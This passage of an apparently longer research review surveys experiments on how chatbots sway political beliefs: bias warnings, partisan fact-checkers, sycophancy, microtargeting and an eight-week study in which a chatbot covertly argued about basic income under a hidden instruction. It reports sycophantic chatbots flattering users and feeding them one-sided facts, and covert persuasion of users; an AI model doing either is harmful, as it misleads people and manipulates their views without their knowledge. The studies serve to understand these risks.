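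Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen and a quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third quarter read that ChatGPT had learned from text that favoured the opposing party. The last quarter read this too, along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi and read about his donations to Democrats, while Democrats saw him with Donald Trump and read about his donation to Trump's inauguration. All the facts and photographs were real, so a truthful campaign could present the same company as an opponent of either party.

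Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who dropped their belief completely was 34.4% with no warning and 22.1% with the strongest warning. The version of the warning without Altman reduced persuasion by 23%.

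The 28% may understate the warning's effect, because the participants had all just agreed with a mistaken statement, and some would probably have agreed less strongly when asked again even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's effect would have been 1.0 point, and the warning would have removed 34% of it.

People who were warned only that AI can be biased changed their views about as much as people who saw no warning. Persuasion fell when people thought the AI was biased against them.

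In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning resisted by arguing. They wrote more than the others, and their messages were more argumentative but not noticeably more dismissive. This fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that people tune out a source they distrust. Yet the warning worked about equally well whether the mistaken belief matched the person's party line or went against it, and its effect was no stronger among committed partisans. People seem to have been reacting to who was speaking more than defending their party's policies.

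This is good evidence that apparent opposition makes a chatbot less persuasive, but it doesn't show that apparent agreement makes one more persuasive, because no participant was told that ChatGPT favored their side. Most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about its politics. A biased chatbot may not need to appear to agree with such people to influence them, as long as they don't come to see it as an opponent. Even if they did, it would keep much of its influence, since over 70% of the shift remained after the strongest warning.

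The study also covered one short conversation with one model. Attacks on AI companies for political bias have become common in the United States, and repeated criticism from politicians people trust could have a larger effect than a paragraph in a survey.

### Fact-checks from either side

Political fit mattered much less when people used chatbots to check the news. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants in total. In the first, everyone used both fact-checking chatbots. In the second, described earlier, most people chose the chatbot on their own side.

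Participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect its side's principles. The researchers listed typical outlets for each chatbot, such as *The Guardian* for one and Fox News for the other, and colour-coded each citation by its political leaning, but they didn't say outright that the chatbots were liberal or conservative. Most people recognised each chatbot's political leaning.

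Trust in a headline rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly confirmed it as true, and fell by about 0.8 points when a chatbot correctly rejected it as false. How politically close people felt to the chatbot had no detectable effect on the fall, and it affected the rise only when a true headline favoured the other side. In that case, people who saw the chatbot as politically distant gained less trust in the headline than people who saw it as moderately distant. This pattern appeared in the first experiment but not in the second, where most people had chosen a chatbot close to their own views.

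People also followed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When a chatbot wrongly confirmed a false headline, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second.

Political fit can affect what people believe by influencing which chatbot they choose, even if it hardly affects how they respond to each verdict. The right-leaning chatbot failed to confirm between 14% and 20% of true headlines, compared with 9% to 12% for the left-leaning one. People who chose the right-leaning chatbot were therefore more likely to lose trust in accurate news, although they hadn't asked for a less accurate service. These error rates come from chatbots that the researchers designed for fact-checking and required to cite independent fact-checkers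 when they could. A partisan operator would have no reason to include that safeguard.

The same feature may help explain why political fit mattered so little here, while DiGiuseppe and Robison found a substantial effect. Readers can inspect the sources that come with a verdict on a specific headline, so they have less need to judge it by who delivers it. An argument about whether tax cuts pay for themselves is harder to check. The warnings could also explain the difference, since DiGiuseppe and Robison told people directly that the chatbot might be biased against their views.

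### How agreement hardens a belief

Someone who already supports gun control can't move far towards supporting it, but can become more extreme or more certain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) measured both changes in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used a version instructed to validate their views, another used a version instructed to challenge them, and the third used the ordinary version. A control group talked with the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

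Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. People who agree with a chatbot's slant are therefore among the least likely to notice it, as Jakesch and colleagues also found with writing assistants.

Sycophantic chatbots usually both validate people and give them one-sided facts, so the third experiment tested the two separately. Some versions of the chatbot supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the person. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's opinions were, and the validation accounted for their enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore be pleasant and supportive without hardening opinions much, provided it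 didn't leave out the facts on the other side.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain mathematically why one-sided facts could mislead even a perfectly logical user. Let $d_0$ be what a user has already seen, $h^*$ the guess she shares with the chatbot and $d_1$ the example it gives her in return. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the real world. A sycophantic one draws them from $p(d_1 \mid h^*)$, the examples she would expect to see if her guess were right. She doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence. Averaged over all the guesses she might make and all the examples she might get, her new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is

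$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel and leave the user's original belief. A large population of such users would therefore get no closer to the truth on average. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her own guess, so users grow more certain of different guesses.

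Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to guess it. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people assume something narrower, such as that each number is two more than the last. A chatbot gave them more examples over two more rounds. If it offers 8, 10 and 12 to someone who has guessed "rises by two", the example fits both the guess and the real rule. The example would be strong evidence for the guess if the chatbot had picked it at random, because few random sets of even numbers rise by two, but it is no evidence if the chatbot picked it to match the guess.

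| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without any instruction to agree, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. In another group, whose chatbot was told to praise people and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule. With about a hundred people in each group, the difference between 5.9% and 11.8% may be chance, but there is no sign that praise itself was the obstacle.

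The comparison with random examples has a weakness, because about 16% of the people who saw them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples. If the most confused people gave up, the random-example group would look more successful than it was. The puzzle also gave people no information except what the chatbot showed them, whereas someone with a mistaken belief about immigration may hear another view from a colleague or a newspaper. But people usually have more at stake in their politics than in a number puzzle, and Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker or stronger for political beliefs.

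United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which a chatbot's agreement makes the user bolder. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a more extreme version, which the chatbot also affirms. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can become certain of something false.

### Why ordinary chatbots can bring people closer together

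Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people who started out on opposite sides ended up closer together after consulting a chatbot, which suggests that agreement doesn't always harden beliefs. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how much tax someone owed, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause 10% inflation. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

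The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the choice the person already leaned toward. Yet after talking with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone did. The gap without a chatbot was about 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversations closed roughly a fifth of it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the gap would grow.

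A more sycophantic version, instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, raised points supporting it 77% of the time. This version removed nearly all of the narrowing but didn't push people further apart than those who had no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore pulled people towards their original leaning, but in the ordinary chatbot, useful information outweighed that pull. People who used the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

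These results fit those of Rathje and colleagues better than they first seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the ordinary chatbots in that study did not affect political attitudes, and that only versions explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. The amount of opposing information people receive seems to matter most. In the decision experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's points went against the person's leaning. In the number puzzle, the chatbot could keep offering examples that gave people no reason to doubt their guess.

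Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people allow for flattery. A user who expects a chatbot to offer six supporting points in every ten will treat an even split as a sign of doubt. If users judge the usual amount of sycophancy correctly, they can correct for it and recover the information in the chatbot's answer. Only sycophancy beyond what they expect will mislead them. Batista and Griffiths instead assume in their model that the user doesn't know the chatbot is choosing examples to please her.

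Some evidence supports this explanation. People who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than less frequent users, which would make sense if they had learned from experience to discount agreement. But the difference may also be because frequent users are better at getting useful answers. The experiment didn't directly measure whether anyone discounted agreement.

It also provides little evidence about beliefs that people share with a group. Few of the 30 tasks involved party loyalty, and errors such as underestimating a tax bill don't tie people to a group. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views on subjects tied to identity. Most beliefs that would define a population segment in the catalogue's sense concern such subjects.

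### What agreement earns

In all three of their experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference when people discussed personal conflicts. Across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants surer that they were in the right, and they trusted and preferred such chatbots. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, these experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with one designed to avoid sycophancy, rather than with no chatbot. Some of the difference may therefore come from the second chatbot making people doubt themselves.

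*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a small GPT-5.4 model: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and one with no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly defended wrong answers. The version told to be accurate still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

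Two hundred people then each discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version and thought it less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. The instructions affected its tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

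Opinions changed in roughly 37% of discussions, about equally often with all four versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the ordinary one. That difference is uncertain because only about 50 people used each version, and the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the more agreeable versions gained approval without changing more minds, and that the ordinary version gave people less reason to doubt themselves than the accurate one did.

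Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users much of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated their more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. So companies have a commercial reason to keep chatbots agreeable but little reason to make them more so. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every model offered more supporting points than opposing ones, but the researchers found no upward trend in this imbalance since 2024.

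Losing people's trust also affects later conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced people's willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations. A chatbot known for opposing a group would therefore be less persuasive to its members in each conversation, and might also have fewer conversations with them.

The worked example suggests that agreement should also increase influence on unrelated questions, and there is evidence that it does among people. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), participants learned about other players' political views and their skill at a shape-sorting task. They thought the players who shared their politics were better at the task, turned to them for advice even when others were more accurate, and were more influenced by them. Pacific Standard's *How Political Polarization Breeds Ignorance*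 quotes the researchers' conclusion that people made this mistake even though they had the information to judge who was the expert.

The rational argument doesn't fully explain this, because someone who can see how well a player sorts shapes doesn't need to guess from the player's politics. The researchers suspect a "halo effect", in which liking one thing about a person makes people think better of everything else about them. If chatbots produce the same effect, a record of accurate answers would not fully protect users from placing too much trust in a chatbot that shares their beliefs.

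None of these AI experiments tested the full sequence, in which a chatbot first agrees with people on politics and then tries to influence them on something else. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest. Their warning made ChatGPT less persuasive about economics even when the belief being discussed went against the person's party line, so perceived political distance reduced its influence where party loyalty gave people little reason to resist. To test agreement in the same way, a chatbot could agree with a random half of its users about an issue such as abortion, then recommend a savings account or a local candidate to all of them. Based on the example, the users it agreed with should follow the recommendation more often, unless they had already learned that chatbots agree with almost anyone.

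## What tailoring messages to groups adds

An operator who knows something about each user can give each group the argument most likely to persuade it, instead of relying on a fixed slant. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, distinguishes tailoring (writing a message to appeal to a particular audience) from targeting (delivering it only to that audience). Choosing who gets which message based on data about individuals or very narrow groups is called microtargeting. Language models make it easy because they can write a new version for every reader in seconds.

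In most experiments, tailored messages are only slightly more persuasive than a good message sent to everyone. Tailoring helps more on some issues than on others, and tailoring to one fact about a person, such as their political party, seems to work about as well as tailoring to several.

### When targeting pays

Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. Message A moves the first group by 3 points and the second by 1, and message B does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone produces an average shift of 2 points. Sending A to the first group and B to the second produces an average shift of 3, so targeting adds 1 point.

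More generally, let $\tau_{mg}$ be the shift that message $m$ produces in group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of the population. Then

$$\text{gain} = \sum_g w_g \max_m \tau_{mg} \;-\; \max_m \sum_g w_g\,\tau_{mg}$$

The first term uses the best message for each group, and the second uses the best single message for everyone. If one message is best for every group, the gain is zero, even when the groups respond very differently. If A moved the groups by 6 and 2 points and B moved them by 3 and 1, the first group would be three times as persuadable as the second, but A would still be the best message for both. Unequal group sizes also reduce the gain. If the first group in the original example made up 90% of voters, A alone would average 2.8 points and targeting could add only 0.2 points.

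The campaign also has to find out which message works on each group. If it picks the right message for a group with probability $q$, the average shift in the original example is $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$. The gain from tailoring is half a point when $q$ is 75% and zero when $q$ is 50%.

Finer targeting makes mistakes more likely, because each estimate relies on fewer people. Say the campaign tests each message on 500 people from each group, and their answers have a standard deviation of 28 points. It will pick the right message for a group about 87% of the time. If it splits each group into four slices that respond alike, only 125 people in each slice see each message, and it will pick correctly about 71% of the time. The campaign becomes less persuasive, with the average shift falling from 2.74 points to 2.43.

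### Whether groups respond differently

Groups rarely seem to respond very differently to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, describe research suggesting that political messages sway people in broadly similar ways, whatever their demographic traits, a pattern known as parallel persuasion. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has produced some of the main evidence for it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reported 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and concluded that its effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite this finding as evidence against a benefit from microtargeting, although they think later studies lean the other way.

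Some messages can still be more persuasive than others. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. It found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were. A campaign can benefit from such differences by testing its ads and sending the best one to everyone.

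Parallel persuasion is also a problem for the catalogue entry's assumption that a message persuades a group more when it fits the group's beliefs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model wrote arguments while playing the part of someone with a particular political affiliation. The arguments persuaded people but worked no better on readers who shared that affiliation.

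The formula applies when the sender wants the same thing from everyone. A campaign that wants its supporters to vote and its opponents to stay at home can gain from targeting even if all voters respond alike. Average effects are a poor measure of such campaigns. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected subgroups differently.

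### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

Public fear of microtargeting owes much to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 American presidential election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at switching voters between candidates by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Its method was to infer people's personalities from their online behaviour and write messages to suit them. The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

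Good evidence supports the inference part of the method. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell that a computer model with 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. Simchon and colleagues also say the firm's actual impact is hard to establish and its early claims were probably exaggerated. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2019 that such targeting contributed to a "democratic crisis", but that was a judgement about the practice, not an estimate of how many votes the firm changed.

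### Ads matched to personality

Simchon and colleagues tested whether AI could automate this kind of tailoring. In four British studies with about 2,850 people in total, participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads on a five-point scale. They also answered questions measuring openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for novelty. A language model scored how well each ad would appeal to open people. The mismatch between person $i$ and ad $j$ was

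$$|z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)|$$

where $z$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations. For real Facebook ads, each extra standard deviation of mismatch went with a rating 0.07 to 0.08 lower. When ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit high or low openness, the drop was 0.03. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, which could be chance.

The researchers calculate that matching ads to readers would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw them. But this figure counts people whose rating of an ad's persuasiveness would cross the middle of the scale, and someone can call an ad persuasive without changing their own view. The researchers defend the measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, replotted the data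 and showed that the ads differed from one another far more than matched ads differed from mismatched ones, so choosing a better ad would have helped more than matching it to the reader.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 people, in which the effect of tailoring varied by trait. People preferred iPhone ads that AI had written for their own level of openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but matching on agreeableness made no difference. With ads for trainers, matching on conscientiousness made no difference either. Appeals for climate action did better when they matched how much a person valued loyalty, fairness or authority, but not care or purity.

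In one of these studies, 196 people read five climate speeches and said how much they would donate to each politician, up to $100. Someone one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more to politicians who used liberal arguments rather than conservative ones. Reading all five speeches probably made their differences obvious. In a stricter test, 320 people each read only one climate speech and one phone ad. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but any effect on what they would pay or donate was too small to distinguish from chance.

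Telling people that AI had written the ads for different personalities did not noticeably change their preferences. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in three studies of political ads with pop-up warnings, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

### Targeting against the best single message

Before paying for targeting, a campaign needs to know whether it works better than sending everyone the best message available. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed video ads to more than 23,000 people to learn which ads worked on whom. Some ads were about an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act, and others were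 about a universal basic income.

More than 5,000 new participants then took part in a simulated campaign. Some saw the ad that did best overall, some saw a random ad, and some saw an ad that a machine-learning model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics. A control group read only basic facts about the policy. Choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. For example, if the best single ad moved people by 1 point, targeted ads would move them by 1.7.

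Targeting by more characteristics added no benefit, which fits the example of the campaign that divided people into groups that were too narrow. The benefit of targeting varied greatly between the two policies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives immigration as an issue on which targeting helped. The benefit was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

Jacobs-Harukawa used a similar design during the 2020 American election, with five ads attacking Joe Biden. In one subgroup, people who supported neither side and had not yet voted, targeted ads reduced the share intending to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points compared with ads shown at random. Showing everyone a better ad might have achieved some of that reduction without targeting.

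In an experiment with 8,587 participants and four issues, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write a new message for each person instead of choosing among existing ads. Some people read a message of about 200 words tailored using up to nine facts about them, such as age, education and party. Others read one tailored to the wrong facts, or one written without personal data. The table shows the effect of each type of message in percentage points, compared with a control group.

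| Issue | Correct facts | Wrong facts | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The average difference between correctly tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored messages were clearly weaker. Each additional fact changed the effect by only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

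On NATO, messages based on correct facts about the reader were much more persuasive than messages based on wrong ones, so GPT-4 made some use of the information. The loss of persuasiveness may have come from writing for a type of person at all. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes, or reduce its members to a stereotype that puts them off. It is also possible that the best argument for these policies is the same for nearly everyone. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested only one model with one kind of prompt, and that they expect other experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

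### Tailoring in conversation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest advantage from using personal data. In the study, 900 people took part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Half the opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

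Compared with a human who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Excluding ties, it was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time ($1.812/2.812$). GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be chance. Having the facts improved GPT-4's odds by about 49% ($1.812/1.219 - 1$), and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

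This effect is large, but the evidence is limited because each version of GPT-4 took part in only about 150 debates. The format may also have favoured tailoring. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, as chatbots do in longer conversations, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. The advantage over human debaters was also less certain on topics people held strong opinions about.

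*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with its far larger British sample, tested three ways of using personal data. Some chatbots received a person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. Others were trained further on conversations that included such information and nine demographic and political facts. The third method gave all this data to the reward model that chose the chatbot's replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The two versions of GPT-4o in the study moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points, so the average gain from personal data was at most about a twentieth of either effect.

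*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 2.5 to 4 points from AI messages and conversations, and no evidence that tailoring worked better than a single generic message.

Even a chatbot instructed to tailor its arguments may do so only weakly. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to a short conversation in which GPT-4o argued for transgender rights or to no conversation. They gave GPT-4o each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral values and instructed it to argue from the values that person held most strongly. Immediately afterwards, support was 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the control group, depending on the measure. After the researchers adjusted for dropouts, the effects a week later were too small to distinguish from zero.

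The experiment had no group that heard a generic argument, so it can't show how much of the initial effect came from tailoring. But the transcripts show that GPT-4o stressed fairness more than any other value in about nine out of ten conversations, whoever it was talking to. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. People who put more weight on loyalty, authority or purity, which GPT-4o rarely emphasised, changed their attitudes less. A model's tendency to favour certain arguments can therefore make it harder for an operator to tailor its messages to different groups.

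Closer matches did correlate with larger immediate gains in warmth towards transgender people. Each extra 10 points of match, on a scale of 0 to 100, went with about 2 more points of warmth. The researchers did not vary the match at random, so closer matching may not have caused the larger gains, and the correlation had disappeared a week later.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a tailored message with. Suppose message A moves half of voters by 4 points and the other half by 3, while message B moves them by 1 and 4. With perfect targeting, everyone moves by 4 points. The apparent benefit of this one campaign depends on what the comparison group receives:

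| Comparison group receives | Its average shift | Apparent gain from targeting |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 4 |
| The message meant for the other group | 2 | 2 |
| A random message | 3 | 1 |
| The best single message | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Crabtree and colleagues compared tailored conversations with no conversation. Simchon and colleagues compared matching ads with mismatched ones, as Matz and colleagues did in most of their studies. Jacobs-Harukawa compared tailored ads with random ones. Tappin and colleagues used the best single ad as their comparison. That is the hardest test, so their positive result counts for more than its size alone would suggest.

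They also had unusual data. Their model had learned from thousands of people's reactions which ad worked on whom, while GPT-4 had to guess from facts such as age and education. Language models can guess badly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants showed no significant change compared with an untailored version. Collecting more facts about people does not solve this problem. A model can infer someone's political preferences from as little as one tweet, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), but it must still work out which argument will persuade them.

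The benefit of tailoring also depends on the issue. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, support for renewable energy was already so high that no message moved it much, which left little room for tailoring to help. Tailoring probably helps most when different groups could support the same policy for different reasons. For example, one person might favour immigration because it helps employers, and another because it reunites families.

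Nearly all these experiments tested a single message or conversation, whereas a chatbot with a memory can learn about a person over months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, though only for five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile drawn from a long survey, and one had no personal data. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and thought it more competent, but to much the same extent with all three versions. Personal data also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

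These conversations weren't political, and the chatbot had no position to promote. Still, memory seemed to affect how much people revealed. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.16 per session without personal data and 0.25 with memory. A chatbot with memory could also record which arguments a person had accepted or rejected. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that companies can see who buys their products, while political campaigns struggle to get reliable information about voters' attitudes and decisions. Months of political conversation could give a chatbot's operator some of that information.

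## How much influence gets through in ordinary use

Outside paid experiments, people mostly ask chatbots for help with work, homework or shopping, and a biased chatbot can influence them only on subjects that come up. When researchers secretly told a chatbot to argue about one policy during eight weeks of everyday use, its users' opinions barely changed.

Politics makes up a small share of what people discuss with chatbots, although that share rises steeply around an election. Social media feeds and search results reach many more people, most of whom never have to ask an AI system anything. In one experiment, a feed's ranking shifted political opinions.

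### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, so that they could control its system prompt. In the summer of 2026 they emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could import a file describing their preferences. For about four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or researching economic data, to get them used to the service. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

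The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of a universal basic income. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same chatbot without the instruction. The group of 632 also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

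Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to explain what a basic income is when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came up. The researchers had it argue against each person's existing view, and they picked a side at random for the few people with no opinion.

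The researchers chose a subject that gave the chatbot a good chance of influencing people. Few Americans have settled views on a basic income, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and the subject fits into everyday conversations about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote the policy. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that studies it as a response to job losses from AI.

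After eight weeks, opinions in the group with the hidden instruction had moved towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations relative to everyone else's, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation had about ten times the effect, 0.36 standard deviations. On the yes-or-no version of the $1,500-a-month question, the hidden argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

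Even the small effect is uncertain. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered a test only for movement towards the chatbot's side, which needs less evidence than a test for movement in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

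### Why so little got through

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across the subject at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. These changes helped raise the share to 60% by the end. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% without them would have taken another 11 weeks.

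The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. People whose chatbot argued for the policy averaged 3.0 such conversations, and people whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. Arguments in favour were easier to work into a conversation, and arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's supposed benefits.

Some mentions did not clearly argue the side the researchers had assigned. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who got at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on each of them was

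$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If rarity alone explained the gap, the group's average would have moved by $0.51 \times 0.36$, or about 0.18 standard deviations, rather than 0.034. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else for a factor of about five. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's vaguer mentions had no effect. If they had some, each clear argument had an even smaller effect.

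Part of the remaining gap is probably because the chatbot said so little about a basic income. The sentences that mentioned it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. The large British experiments described earlier found that persuasion increases with the number of factual claims, and a two-sentence aside can include very few.

Some of the remaining difference may be because the effect fades over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while the hidden arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. In the 24 hours before that survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation where the subject could come up. Among them, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14 standard deviations, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The comparison is rough, because people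 who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from people who don't.

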